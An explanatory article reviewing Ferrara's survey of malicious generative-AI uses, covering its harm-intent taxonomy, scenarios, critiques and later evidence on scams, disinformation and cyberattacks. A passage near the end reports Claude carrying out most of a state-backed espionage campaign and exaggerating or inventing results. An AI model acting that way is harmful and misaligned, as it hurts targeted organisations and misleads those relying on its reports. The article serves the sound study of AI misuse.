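# Emilio Ferrara's "GenAI Against Humanity": a catalogue of malicious uses of generative AI

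## What is "GenAI Against Humanity", and what does it argue?

*GenAI against humanity* is a survey article by the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara on how people can use generative artificial intelligence to deceive, defraud, harass or control others. Ferrara posted a first version in October 2023, ten months after the launch of ChatGPT, and the *Journal of Computational Social Science* published the final version in 2024. Ferrara sorts misuses by harm and by intent, illustrates them with short scenarios, and closes with six safeguards.

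Generative AI (GenAI) means AI systems that produce new text, images, audio or video. Ferrara contrasts them with older AI, which recognised patterns or made predictions. A large language model (LLM) is a generative system trained on a very large body of text to produce new text. Ferrara loosely describes an LLM as drawing on its training data when it answers. More precisely, training adjusts the numbers inside the model, and the model computes its answer from those numbers without looking up the original texts.

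A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, recording or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. A synthetic identity is an invented person, with a generated face, voice, documents or life story. The two create different problems for anyone trying to expose them, because only a deepfake shows a real person who can come forward and deny it.

Ferrara is a professor of computer science at the University of Southern California (USC). Ferrara directs the HUMANS Lab there and studies social bots (automated accounts that pose as people) and influence operations, according to Tech Policy Press' profile *Emilio Ferrara*. Federal investigations into Russian interference in the 2016 US election later cited Ferrara's analysis of bots in that campaign, according to USC Annenberg's *Emilio Ferrara fuses communications with computer science*.

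### Publication and genre

The first version of *GenAI Against Humanity*, dated 1 October 2023, is 11 pages long and is labelled as a submission to Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Ferrara posted a second version on 12 October. The Journal of Computational Social Science received the manuscript on 10 November and accepted it on 21 January 2024. The journal labelled it a "survey article" and printed it on pages 549 to 569 of its seventh volume.

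The first version already contained the classification, the scenarios and the safeguards. For the journal, Ferrara added three short passages. One defines generative AI and LLMs. Another explains that more people can now use them because computing power has become cheaper, open-source tools more plentiful, and interfaces simple enough for non-specialists. The last compares the European Union's plan to regulate AI systems according to their level of risk with China's emphasis on data control, national security and social stability.

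The passage on access is short but important to the argument. Fraud and forgery are old, and Ferrara grants that the abuse of new technology is "barely news", so the case for alarm depends on something having changed. *What Are The Risks of Living in a GenAI Synthetic Reality?* (2024), a follow-up that reuses the classification, acknowledges that misinformation and deception predate the digital age, but argues that convincing fakes are now cheaper to make and require little skill.

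The article is better described as a viewpoint than a survey. It has 30 references, four of them to Ferrara's own earlier work, and a table of 14 news articles from outlets such as the Wall Street Journal, the Guardian and CBS News. Ferrara ran no experiment, and the data statement reads "No data was used in this work." The article also doesn't describe a method for finding and selecting studies, as a systematic review would. In the abstract, Ferrara promises both a synthesis of research and a vision of harms that may arrive in the near future. In a December 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ferrara called the piece a "viewpoint" and named the exploration of safeguards as a gap in the research.

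Plenty of other writing on the subject has the same limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an international affairs think tank, reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harm generative AI does to the information environment. It found much discussion of threats but few measurements of impact.

The abstract and conclusion both describe the paper as discussing sophisticated malware, and the conclusion also mentions the use of LLMs as intermediaries in malware attacks, but no section covers either topic. The closest example is a scenario in which a fake guide to removing a computer virus directs the user to download malicious software, which is more a scam than a technical attack.

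### From faces to whole societies

Ferrara opens with a 2019 fraud that used a cloned voice, sets out the matrix of harms and intents, and then moves from harm to individuals to harm to societies.

The catalogue begins with deepfakes and invented faces. One website sold pictures of non-existent people at $2.99 each, or a thousand for $1,000. Another gave them away, and a third company could animate them and make them talk. Ferrara names spies, propagandists and online harassers among those already hiding behind generated faces. Malicious users need no special access, because the faces sold legitimately to game designers work equally well for fake profiles.

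After invented faces, Ferrara turns to false alibis. If software can place anyone in any scene, a suspect can fabricate proof of having been elsewhere. Ferrara takes the term "plausible deniability" from an article on the website InWeb3, which also raises the problem of attribution. Investigators struggle to trace an act to the person responsible when that person can fake identities and locations. In 2023, Ferrara used the term to mean supporting a lie with fabricated evidence. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) gives more weight to the reverse case, in which a guilty party dismisses true evidence as fake. This works without any forgery, as long as the public knows that forgery is easy. Ferrara now considers the resulting loss of trust more dangerous than any single fake, and warns that societies may come to discount digital evidence altogether.

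Ferrara then discusses attacks on individuals. Spear phishing uses information about one target to tailor a fraudulent message, unlike ordinary phishing, which sends a generic message to many people. Ferrara observes that criminals once aimed spear phishing mainly at governments and businesses, and predicts that it will spread now that AI tools can gather personal details from many sources. The unstated assumption is that researching a victim by hand is worthwhile only when the victim is rich or important, and that automation makes it worthwhile for far less valuable targets. The same reasoning supports Ferrara's concern that one person with fake accounts and automated phone calls could keep up a harassment campaign that used to need a group.

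The section on fake people begins with JPMorgan Chase, which bought a student-aid platform that supposedly had 4.25 million accounts and found that only 300,000 were genuine. Ferrara writes that the vendor allegedly hired a data scientist to invent the rest, so the case illustrates what fake customers can be worth but is little evidence about generative AI. The passage on cloned voices is more relevant. A few seconds of speech from social media are enough to copy a voice, and Ferrara describes scams in which parents hear what sounds like their child asking for a ransom. A copied voice might also get past the voice checks that some financial companies use to identify customers.

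Ferrara's discussion of disinformation relies mostly on NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. When its researchers asked ChatGPT for content based on false narratives, the model produced it about 80 percent of the time. Ferrara stresses speed and variety as much as persuasiveness, because a user can get many cleanly written versions of the same falsehood within seconds, with no sources attached.

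The final stage covers surveillance, censorship and synthetic environments, where Ferrara thinks misuse could be most catastrophic. Governments could combine facial recognition with other personal data to predict what people will do. An authoritarian regime could use the models that filter harmful posts to censor dissent. The owners of immersive virtual worlds could bias them towards a product or an ideology, and manipulated opinion could affect elections and stock markets.

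This is the least developed part of the argument. Ferrara never explains what generative AI adds to facial recognition. Facial recognition recognises and predicts, so it belongs to the older kind of AI under the published version's definition. The censorship worry is easier to follow, since Ferrara at least identifies a plausible abuser and notes that LLMs can detect and remove harmful content efficiently.

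The idea of synthetic environments has lasted longest in Ferrara's later work, though its meaning has changed. In 2023 it referred to virtual reality, augmented reality and the "metaverse". By 2026 Ferrara was using "synthetic reality" for any setting in which generated content, invented people and automated conversation reinforce one another. Chatbots and personalised feeds are enough to create such a setting. *Charting the Landscape of Nefarious Uses of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrara, 2024) applied the catalogue to a single field, election interference.

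### The same capability, used well and badly

Ferrara does not conclude that generative AI is bad on balance. The article's other main claim is that the technology is dual-use, meaning that one capability serves both good and harmful ends. A table of 11 cases sets an opportunity beside a danger:

| Capability | Opportunity | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Recreating historical artefacts | Restoration of damaged works | Fakes that sellers pass off as genuine |
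| Personalised content | Better recommendations for viewers and shoppers | Propaganda fitted to each reader |
| Voice cloning | Historical voices for teaching; digital carers | Fake recordings for scams or security breaches |
| Voice-based services | More natural spoken help | Convincing scam calls |
| Medical images | Teaching cases that protect patient privacy | Misdiagnosis, research fraud, insurance scams |
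| Virtual and augmented reality | Realistic training and education | Distorted history, psychological harm |
| Translation | Conversation across languages in real time | Deliberate mistranslation that stirs conflict |
| Automated social media posts | Steady contact between businesses and customers | Account networks that imitate popular movements |
| Medical information | Wider awareness of common conditions | Harmful advice |
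| Advertising | Help with product descriptions | False or exaggerated claims |
| Financial reports | Help for analysts | Invented figures that mislead investors |

The last four dangers in the table repeat, almost word for word, malicious uses that Ferrara has already listed. The table adds a legitimate counterpart to each.

Medical images are a good test case because researchers have since studied both sides. Radiologists learn by looking at many scans, but rare diseases provide few. A generator trained on real scans can produce more. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* discusses the planned use of such data in the European Health Data Space. It gives brain tumours as an example of a condition with few real scans, and predicts that synthetic ones will let students see a wider range of cases. Other researchers have begun to study whether general-purpose tools are good enough.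 *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education* examines the teaching quality of synthetic brain images of children.

The privacy benefit is less certain than Ferrara's table implies. *Generative artificial intelligence*, an article on synthetic datasets in dentistry, warns that a generator may reproduce enough of its training material, such as the date of a visit or the time of an exposure, to identify a patient. It proposes removing identifying details from the training images by hand.

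An insurer, a journal editor or a doctor may mistake a fake scan for a real one. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes this from the more familiar worry that an AI system will misread a real scan. Specialists do not reliably spot fakes. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* gives a second-hand account of a 2025 experiment by Tordjman and colleagues with 264 synthetic chest X-rays and 17 experienced radiologists from 12 hospitals. The radiologists identified 41 percent of the synthetic images when nobody had warned them, and 75 percent once they knew that some were present. A forger may not need specialised medical software either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Google to make X-rays showing particular diseases, which they tested in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized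 chest radiographs*.

Together, these studies show that realism creates both the benefit and the danger, which is harder to see when the two are listed separately. A synthetic X-ray convincing enough to train a radiologist is also convincing enough to support a false insurance claim, so making the images less realistic would spoil both uses. The classroom use differs from the fraud in whether the person looking at the scan knows where it came from.

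Ferrara recommends a cost-benefit analysis before anyone deploys a generative system, to decide whether each opportunity outweighs its danger, but the article does not contain one. For medical images, the analysis would need estimates of how much synthetic cases improve training, how often forged scans reach insurers or clinics, what each forgery costs, and what checking would cost. Ferrara supplies none of these, and without them the table can mislead, because its layout makes the opportunity and danger in every row look evenly matched. Translation is the clearest example. It has an obvious everyday use, but the article cites no case of anyone using AI to mistranslate on purpose and start a conflict.

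### Writing for alarm

The title echoes "crimes against humanity" and presents the technology as the aggressor, although people are responsible for nearly every misuse in the article. Headings such as "Kidnapped by a bot?" and "All systems down" read like those of a thriller. In the abstract, Ferrara asks readers to "Picture living in a world" of perfect deepfakes, and in the introduction to "Imagine a world". He then asks them to imagine being Tom Cruise in 2021, opening a social media feed and finding golf videos of himself that he never recorded.

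The vignettes work well for a general reader because they need no technical knowledge and put the reader in the position of the target, which is how most people will encounter a cloned voice or a tailored scam. They also suit a magazine for computing professionals, where Ferrara first sent the piece, and they remained in the version published in an academic journal.

The method also makes it hard to tell what has happened from what might. The Cruise deepfakes were real, but Ferrara uses them as a frightening example and concedes only many pages later that they were "relatively harmless". Ferrara also writes that generative AI has "already enabled" many scenarios that used to sound like science fiction, but "already enabled" covers both tricks that people have played and tricks that they merely could play. A reader who wants to know how much of this existed in 2023 has to separate the two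 sentence by sentence.

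## How does the paper classify malicious uses, and how have other researchers received it?

Ferrara's classification combines three intents with four types of harm in a matrix of 12 cells.

Ferrara defines deception as misleading people or organisations, for instance through scams, impersonation or other fraud. Propaganda means promoting a political, ideological or commercial agenda, often by distorting facts or playing on emotions. Dishonesty means concealing or misrepresenting the truth for personal gain, competitive advantage or another ulterior motive.

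The first type of harm is harm to the person, which covers identity theft, breaches of privacy and defamation. Financial and economic damage includes fraud and market manipulation. Information manipulation is the spread of misinformation, fake news and other deceptive content. Societal, socio-technical and infrastructural damage covers threats to democratic processes, social cohesion and technological systems.

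Ferrara presents the matrix as a figure and explains two of its cells in the text. Impersonating someone to steal their identity combines deception with harm to the person. A fake news campaign to sway public opinion combines propaganda with information manipulation. Both are easy to classify because each has a single obvious motive and kind of damage.

### Nineteen scenarios, each sorted once

Ferrara never places the article's scenarios in the matrix. One table sorts nine of them by intent alone, and another sorts ten by harm alone:

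| Sorted by | Class | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Dishonesty | Student essays; fake research papers |
| Intent | Propaganda | Imitated statements by public figures; mass-produced propaganda; fake historical documents |
| Intent | Deception | Fake product reviews; invented testimonies; scam emails; legal documents with hidden clauses |
| Harm | Personal | Invented profiles; automated harassment; false evidence and alibis |
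| Harm | Financial | Fake financial reports; scripts for scam calls |
| Harm | Informational | Networks of automated accounts; false medical advice; deceptive advertisements |
| Harm | Societal | Fake technical support; biased or prejudiced content |

Most entries describe a request to an LLM and the response. In one dishonesty scenario, someone asks for a research paper on an invented Alzheimer's drug and receives one that looks legitimate. In a propaganda scenario, someone asks for a fake letter from Napoleon to Josephine about his plans for Waterloo, which could mislead historians. In a deception scenario, a landlord gets a rental agreement with subtle wording that allows rent increases without notice.

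The scenarios in the other table are similar. In one, someone runs hundreds of Twitter accounts that all push one political line. In another, someone obtains a detailed itinerary for a conference in Boston to use as an alibi. In a third, someone generates a quarterly report with invented profits.

No scenario is labelled with both an intent and a harm, so readers must work out for themselves which cell each one belongs in. A script for a scam call is easy to place, since Ferrara lists it under financial harm and the intent is plainly deception. Fake technical support is harder, because it appears under societal damage although the victim is one person who loses data or control of a device. The Napoleon letter counts as propaganda, but a forger who sold the same letter to a collector would be after money. Readers can't tell the intent from a request and its output, because it depends on what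 somebody means to do with the output.

Ferrara classifies impersonation inconsistently. His definition of deception includes impersonation as an example, but his table lists the impersonation of celebrities and public figures under propaganda.

### Classifying the New Hampshire robocall

A real incident illustrates the overlap. Around the time of New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Ferrara cites the case in the 2026 paper as an example of voter manipulation.

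The robocall caused at least three of the four kinds of harm. The caller impersonated Biden, which is harm to the person, and gave voters a false message, which is information manipulation. The call was also an attempt to keep people from voting, which is societal damage because it threatens a democratic process.

The intents are also hard to separate. The caller misled voters about who was speaking, which is deception. The attempt to lower turnout presumably served a political agenda, which makes it propaganda. If the caller hoped to gain an advantage by misrepresenting the truth, it was also dishonesty. The call fits six of the 12 cells if we count only deception and propaganda, and nine if we include dishonesty.

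A classification can reasonably list several harms for one incident, because one act can hurt several people in different ways. The overlap between intents is a more serious problem. Deception is usually a method for getting money, winning elections or hurting someone, while propaganda is closer to a purpose. Dishonesty, as Ferrara defines it, covers nearly every deception with a selfish motive. Two careful readers could therefore classify the same incident differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

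The matrix also omits the channel a misuser relies on, which mattered a great deal in New Hampshire. According to Ferrara, enforcement after the robocalls there targeted both the message and the telephone infrastructure that carried it. Labelling the call "deception" or "information manipulation" would not have led a regulator to the phone companies.

### Motives with no column

Some misuses fit none of the intents well. One of Ferrara's own scenarios is automated harassment, in which accounts post a stream of insults about one person. The harasser may deceive nobody and promote nothing, and may only want the target to suffer. The matrix includes the resulting harm, but cruelty is not among the intents it lists.

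Extortion and sexual abuse raise the same difficulty. Someone who threatens to publish a fake sexual image can admit to the victim that it is fake, because the threat still works. Making such an image can itself be abuse, whether or not anyone believes it is real. Ferrara's list of intents omits these uses, although he mentions blackmail and non-consensual pornography elsewhere in the article.

Two of the scenarios need no malicious actor. In one, a user asks an LLM to describe different cultures and gets stereotypes. In the other, a user asks for natural remedies for a heart condition and gets advice that could be dangerous, most likely to the user. These are system faults, which would become misuse if somebody spread the prejudiced text or the bad advice on purpose. The distinction matters because a developer can correct a fault through further training and testing, but a determined misuser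 will look for a way around the correction.

Ferrara anticipates the complaint about missing motives. He acknowledges that the three intents do not cover every motive and offers them as "a guide" for thinking about misuse. This is a fair answer, since a guide can be useful without being complete, but it doesn't address the complaint about overlap. Overlap matters because Ferrara also expects the framework to help people anticipate threats and devise specific countermeasures, and the categories would then need to separate cases that call for different responses.

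### A classification built from reported cases

Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) based *Generative AI Misuse* on reports of actual misuse. The team, from Google DeepMind and two other Google units, first drew up an initial list of tactics from the literature. They then gathered media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using a tool that monitors millions of online sources and a manual keyword search. Removing duplicates and irrelevant reports left 191 cases. Two of the researchers read each report independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and revised the categories as new patterns appeared.

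They recorded what a person did with the AI (the tactic) separately from why the person did it (the goal). Ferrara's intents mix tactics and goals.

In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used a generative system's ordinary abilities rather than attacking the system itself. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person, which accounts for 55 of the 249 tactic uses in the team's breakdown by goal, or about 22 percent. Scaling and amplification (using AI to produce or spread material in bulk) made up 13 percent, and falsification, such as forging documents or inventing images of events, 12 percent. Marchal and colleagues describe these last two figures as shares of cases, but they are much closer to shares of tactic uses, in which a case involving two tactics counts twice.

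The team lists 16 goals, including one for unclear cases. Influencing opinion was the most common, at 27 percent. Making money from products or services followed at 21 percent, then scams and fraud at 18 percent. Harassment accounted for about 6 percent.

The breakdown shows why it helps to separate tactics from motives. Impersonation was used for scams 22 times and for opinion manipulation 20 times, so it is hard to infer the motive from the fact that someone cloned a voice. Sexual imagery made without consent was used for profit 11 times, harassment eight times, fraud twice and opinion manipulation once. The researchers treat such imagery as a separate tactic because it is so damaging, and they list sexual extortion as a fraud strategy. They count biased output as misuse only if someone causes it deliberately.

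They classify the New Hampshire call as impersonation. They list voter suppression as a strategy under opinion manipulation. That is also an awkward fit, since a caller can keep people at home without changing what they think of any candidate.

The percentages for goals are also less certain than they look. The researchers inferred each goal from press coverage and describe the result as "an educated guess". The goals avoid overlap partly because the researchers decided in advance to record only one main goal per case. News organisations also favour sensational incidents, so the shares among reported cases may not match those among all cases.

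### What propagandists wanted in India and Taiwan

Press reports rarely explain a misuser's motives at length. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) asked some of the people involved. They interviewed 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, and recorded 64 hours of conversation over 55 interviews. They found the first participants through experts and existing contacts, and those participants referred them to others.

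The Taiwanese fieldwork ran from 20 December 2023 to 19 January 2024, around a national election. The team interviewed "defenders" there, people who track or counter manipulation, including fact-checkers, journalists and civic technologists. The team worked in India in June 2024, mostly after that year's election, and also interviewed people who make political content, such as influencers and campaign consultants.

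Defenders in both places had expected deceptive attacks on candidates to be the main misuse. They saw relatively few. Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of candidates by whether they flatter or attack the candidate, and by whether the use of AI is obvious:

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate authorised, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
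| Attacking | "Deep roasts", such as a filter that turns the user into an angry candidate | "Deepfakes", such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

Their definition of a deepfake is narrower than the usual one, because they reserve the word for hidden attacks.

Deception was not the main motive in either place. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and many made their use of AI obvious to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. One consultant's team made a candidate's picture look like a cartoon so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph, and the consultant thought it still conveyed its message.

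In Taiwan, defenders worried more about distortion, meaning attempts to amplify some stories and drown out others. For example, propagandists can use AI to reword the same message across many posts, so that it looks like the opinion of many independent people. Such posts appeared after a mistranslated government alert reported a satellite flyover as a missile launch. Defenders also described propagandists using AI to work in several languages and to turn text into video, which fact-checkers find harder to trace.

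These findings support Ferrara's decision to separate propaganda from deception. Under his definition, propaganda only "often" distorts facts, so the category can include an openly artificial campaign video. The findings also show that whether a video counts as malicious can depend on whether the audience knows AI was used and whether the person portrayed agreed to it, but Ferrara's matrix records neither factor.

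The evidence on motives is stronger for India than for Taiwan, because the Indian creators described their own motives while the Taiwanese defenders inferred those of their opponents. The Indian creators were probably more cautious, though, in agreeing to recorded interviews, than people who run anonymous accounts. Daepp and colleagues note that fear of prosecution does little to restrain anonymous or foreign groups.

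### Ferrara's own revisions

Ferrara has moved away from sorting misuses by intent. In the paper on election interference, Ferrara sorts them by technique: deepfakes, networks of automated accounts, targeted misinformation and synthetic identities. Ferrara also lists countermeasures for each technique, which the original matrix does not include.

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (January 2026), Ferrara keeps the original taxonomy's four types of harm but widens them. Personal harm now explicitly includes sexual imagery made without consent, harassment and psychological distress. Financial damage includes the money honest firms spend checking whether evidence is genuine. Societal damage includes tampering with AI models before people download and use them. Propaganda and deception remain examples of misuse, but Ferrara groups the real cases by setting, such as business fraud, elections and forged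 paperwork.

The larger addition is a harm that cuts across the other four, which Ferrara calls epistemic and institutional integrity. "Epistemic" refers to how people come to know what is true. People may believe convincing fakes, or they may develop the general distrust of evidence that Ferrara warns about. Courts, elections, journalism and finance are vulnerable to both because their procedures assume that most evidence is authentic and that somebody can check it.

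Ferrara also divides "synthetic reality", the setting in which fakes reinforce one another, into four layers. The first is the generated content. The second is identity, the person the content seems to come from, such as a cloned executive or an invented witness whose accounts stay consistent for months. The third is interaction, automated conversation that adapts to its target, such as a chatbot running a romance scam.

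The fourth layer, institutions, concerns routines that made sense when forgery was hard and are less safe now that it is easy. A bank employee treats a familiar voice as proof of identity. An official trusts paperwork because it looks real. An editor assumes that staff have time to check whatever matters and that a correction will reach the people who saw the false claim.

These terms make the New Hampshire robocall easier to describe. It combined generated audio with a stolen identity and disrupted an election, but it involved little interaction because it was an automated message. A case can involve several layers because they build on one another.

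The revision still has problems as a way of sorting cases. Ferrara calls the fourth layer "synthetic institutions", but describes real institutions under strain. A misuser can fabricate content, identity and interaction, but the institution is usually the target. The new cross-cutting harm also overlaps with societal damage, which already includes the loss of trust in institutions. The layers are more useful for explaining how one fake makes another more credible than for deciding how to classify an incident.

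### Citations and listings

In their introduction, Marchal and colleagues cite Ferrara's original article as one of six works that use foresight or hypothetical scenarios to map malicious uses of AI. To justify their own study, they then argue that researchers still know too little about how people exploit the tools in practice. They do not assess Ferrara's matrix in this passage.

The article also appears in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which added it in December 2024 with 12 other documents (*Repository Updates*, 2024). The repository collects published classifications of AI risk and recodes their contents under common headings so that users can compare them. Its entry for Ferrara summarises the three intents and four harms but includes no evaluation of them.

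The repository's staff face the same problem of overlap. When a risk belongs to several domains, as AI-generated disinformation does, they assign it to the one that seems most appropriate. A year later, the collection had grown to more than 1,700 coded risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), so Ferrara's categories are a very small part of it. The December 2024 additions also included official documents from the United States and China, but this is not evidence that either government used Ferrara's work.

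The Social Science Research Council's MediaWell site lists Ferrara's article with its abstract and no commentary. Neither listing contains a test of the matrix or an argument against it.

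## How good is the paper's evidence, and which of its scenarios have happened?

Ferrara's claim that generative AI is already dangerous depends on a small number of real cases, which can now be checked more closely against court records, press interviews and NewsGuard's reports. The voice fraud that opens the article may well have involved AI, but nobody has proved it. None of the prosecutors, witnesses or companies has said that generative AI was used in the three fake-account cases.

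### A phone call that nobody recorded

In March 2019, the head of a British energy firm got a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller asked for €220,000 ($243,000) to be sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and the firm's head paid. Ferrara states as fact that the voice was AI-generated.

The attribution came from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The director had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Kirsch had also tried a commercial voice-cloning product on his own voice and thought the result sounded real. His test shows thieves could have cloned the voice in 2019, but it doesn't establish that they did.

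Euler Hermes, the insurer, had no recording of the call and did not know which software the thieves had used, according to a Washington Post story reprinted in the NZ Herald. The police investigation ended without the insurer learning of any suspect. A talented human mimic would have left the same evidence. Voice cloning is still plausible, because the director had spoken to his boss several times before, and the security company Symantec told the Post that it knew of at least three frauds that used imitations of executives' voices. But Symantec did not name the victims and would not say whether this firm was among them.

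Much of the fraud was conventional. The thieves called late on a Friday, invented a deadline and emailed the payment details. They failed to get a second payment because a promised reimbursement had not arrived and the new call came from an Austrian number. The impostor called again while the director was on the phone with his real boss.

### Fake customers made by older methods

Ferrara introduces the fake accounts at JPMorgan's acquisition, Wells Fargo and PayPal with the claim that generative AI can produce such accounts at scale.

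The JPMorgan case went to trial, and testimony there described a method of faking customers that needs no generative model. In 2021 Charlie Javice, the founder of the student-aid company Frank, asked its director of engineering to make an artificial list of customers. The director refused, so Javice hired an outside data scientist, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Startup CEO Charlie Javice Sentenced To 85 Months In Prison*. The data scientist, Adam Kapelner, testified that he made millions of fake users by recombining details of Frank's real ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Charlie Javice Convicted of Defrauding JPMorgan Over Deal* (2025). Prosecutors called the data "synthetic", a word that people now associate with generative AI.

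The fakes did not have to be convincing either. JPMorgan relied on an outside company that confirmed the number of rows in the data, and Kapelner testified that a few phone calls would have exposed the invented customers. Javice paid Kapelner $18,000 for the fake data. She and a colleague also bought real data on 4.5 million students for $105,000, to give the bank when it wanted to contact its new customers.

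According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts in the names of real, existing customers from 2002 to 2016. They forged signatures and changed contact details so that customers would not find out. The department's account does not mention AI.

The PayPal case comes closest to Ferrara's point, because automation was central to it. The company had offered $10 to people who opened an account, and "bot farms" opened many to collect the money. PayPal closed 4.5 million accounts, according to Finextra's *PayPal reveals 4.5 million accounts were ‘illegitimate’, shares plummet*. A program that fills in forms can open such accounts without inventing a face or a life story. All three cases show that fake accounts can be lucrative, but also that fraudsters could already make millions of them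 without generative AI.

### What the 80 percent figure measured

The claim that ChatGPT complied with about 80 percent of requests for false narratives comes from a real test, but Ferrara leaves out details that change its meaning. *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a January 2023 test in which the testers asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false narratives from NewsGuard's catalogue, often in the voice of a known conspiracy theorist or a state news agency. ChatGPT produced 80 of them. Some took as many as five attempts, so 80 percent is the share of narratives the testers eventually obtained, and the share of individual requests that succeeded must have been lower.

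Ferrara's source for the figure is a follow-up from March, *Despite OpenAI's Promises, the Company's New AI Tool Produces Misinformation More Frequently* (Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster, 2023). NewsGuard gave the same prompts to GPT-4, OpenAI's newer model, which produced all 100 narratives. The 80 percent figure was for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Ferrara therefore understated the result for the better model, which had been available for more than six months when his article first appeared. However, NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it ended with a correction. GPT-3.5 included disclaimers in 51 of its 100 answers, and GPT-4 in 23.

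NewsGuard's 2023 tests measured how readily a chatbot would help a propagandist. Its later audits also cover what a chatbot might tell an ordinary person who asks about the news.

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Leading prompts on 100 false narratives | GPT-3.5 produced 80 |
| March 2023 | The same prompts | GPT-4 produced 100 |
| August 2025 | Ten false claims, put to ten chatbots in neutral, leading and malicious wording | 35 percent false answers, up from 18 percent a year earlier |
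| January 2026 | Ten false claims, put to 11 chatbots | More than 28 percent false answers |

The August 2025 percentages come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the description of its prompts from Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), and the latest result from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Both the prompts and the systems changed, so the fall from 80 to 28 percent doesn't show a trend. In August 2026, chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 test questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, according to the headline of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), though some of the AI summaries above search results warranted more caution.

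None of these tests measures how often propagandists use chatbots. Ferrara blurs the distinction between possible and actual misuse most in the table that sorts scenarios by intent. In its title, he describes them as examples of malicious deployments "in the Real World", but the entries are hypothetical prompts about an invented phone, health supplement and government policy. He names no model and prints no output, so the table doesn't document a test of the prompts either.

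### Scams and impersonation

The best-known successor to the 2019 call has stronger evidence behind it, because the police themselves described the fabrication. In early 2024, Hong Kong police said an employee had joined what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues and then transferred money to several accounts. Ferrara recounts in the 2026 paper that the fraudsters had built the meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings. The victim was the British engineering company Arup, which lost HK$200 million (about $25 million), roughly a hundred times the loss in 2019.

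Ferrara includes Arup in a "case bank" chosen to cover different kinds of misuse. He calls the cases "illustrative lower bounds" because many victims never go public. That is fair, but cases chosen for variety cannot show how common any of these frauds is.

For tailored phishing, an experiment provides a cleaner test of Ferrara's prediction. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 participants into four groups. They measured how many people clicked a link in the email they received:

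| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing message | 12 percent |
| Message written by human experts | 54 percent |
| Message researched and written by AI | 54 percent |
| AI message with human help | 56 percent |

The AI only matched the experts, but that is enough to support Ferrara's prediction that spear phishing will spread, because automated research is cheaper. The groups were small, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. A click alone is also not a theft, because the victim must still enter a password or send money.

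Criminals now use AI to clone voices and tailor scams, and individual losses can be enormous. Official statistics show that online fraud is growing, but not how much of the growth comes from AI. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 put reported losses at $16.6 billion, up from $12.5 billion in 2023. That figure covers internet crime of every kind, and victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the message that fooled them.

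### Cyberattacks

Ferrara promised to discuss malware but mostly didn't. Malware has since become one of the better-documented areas of misuse, because AI companies can see what users do with their models and several now publish reports on the accounts they shut down.

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* described a criminal who used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* attributed a campaign against about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, and the attackers got into a small number of their targets. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so the attackers had to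 check its output.

In most of the 2023 scenarios, an LLM writes a piece of text and a person does the rest, and in two it runs social media accounts. None has an LLM breaking into computer systems. The espionage campaign used a model as an agent, a system that carries out a series of actions with little supervision. It is not yet clear how typical that is. OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (October 2025) described a more familiar pattern, in which attackers added AI to existing methods to work faster.

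Threat reports are good evidence that an attack occurred, but they don't reliably show how often such attacks occur. A company finds only the misuse that its monitoring detects, and it can't monitor people who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

Attackers have also used AI models to spread malicious software. In 2025, security researchers reported that models someone had uploaded to a major sharing site ran such software when a user loaded them. Ferrara's later collection includes this case. The fake virus-removal guide in the 2023 article likewise depends on somebody trusting a download.

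### Bots, elections and the dispute over AI disinformation

One of the article's disinformation scenarios had happened before it was published. Ferrara imagined an LLM running hundreds of Twitter accounts. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, which Ferrara cites, had found 1,140 accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts. The accounts mostly promoted suspicious websites and cryptocurrency, so the motive was probably money rather than politics.

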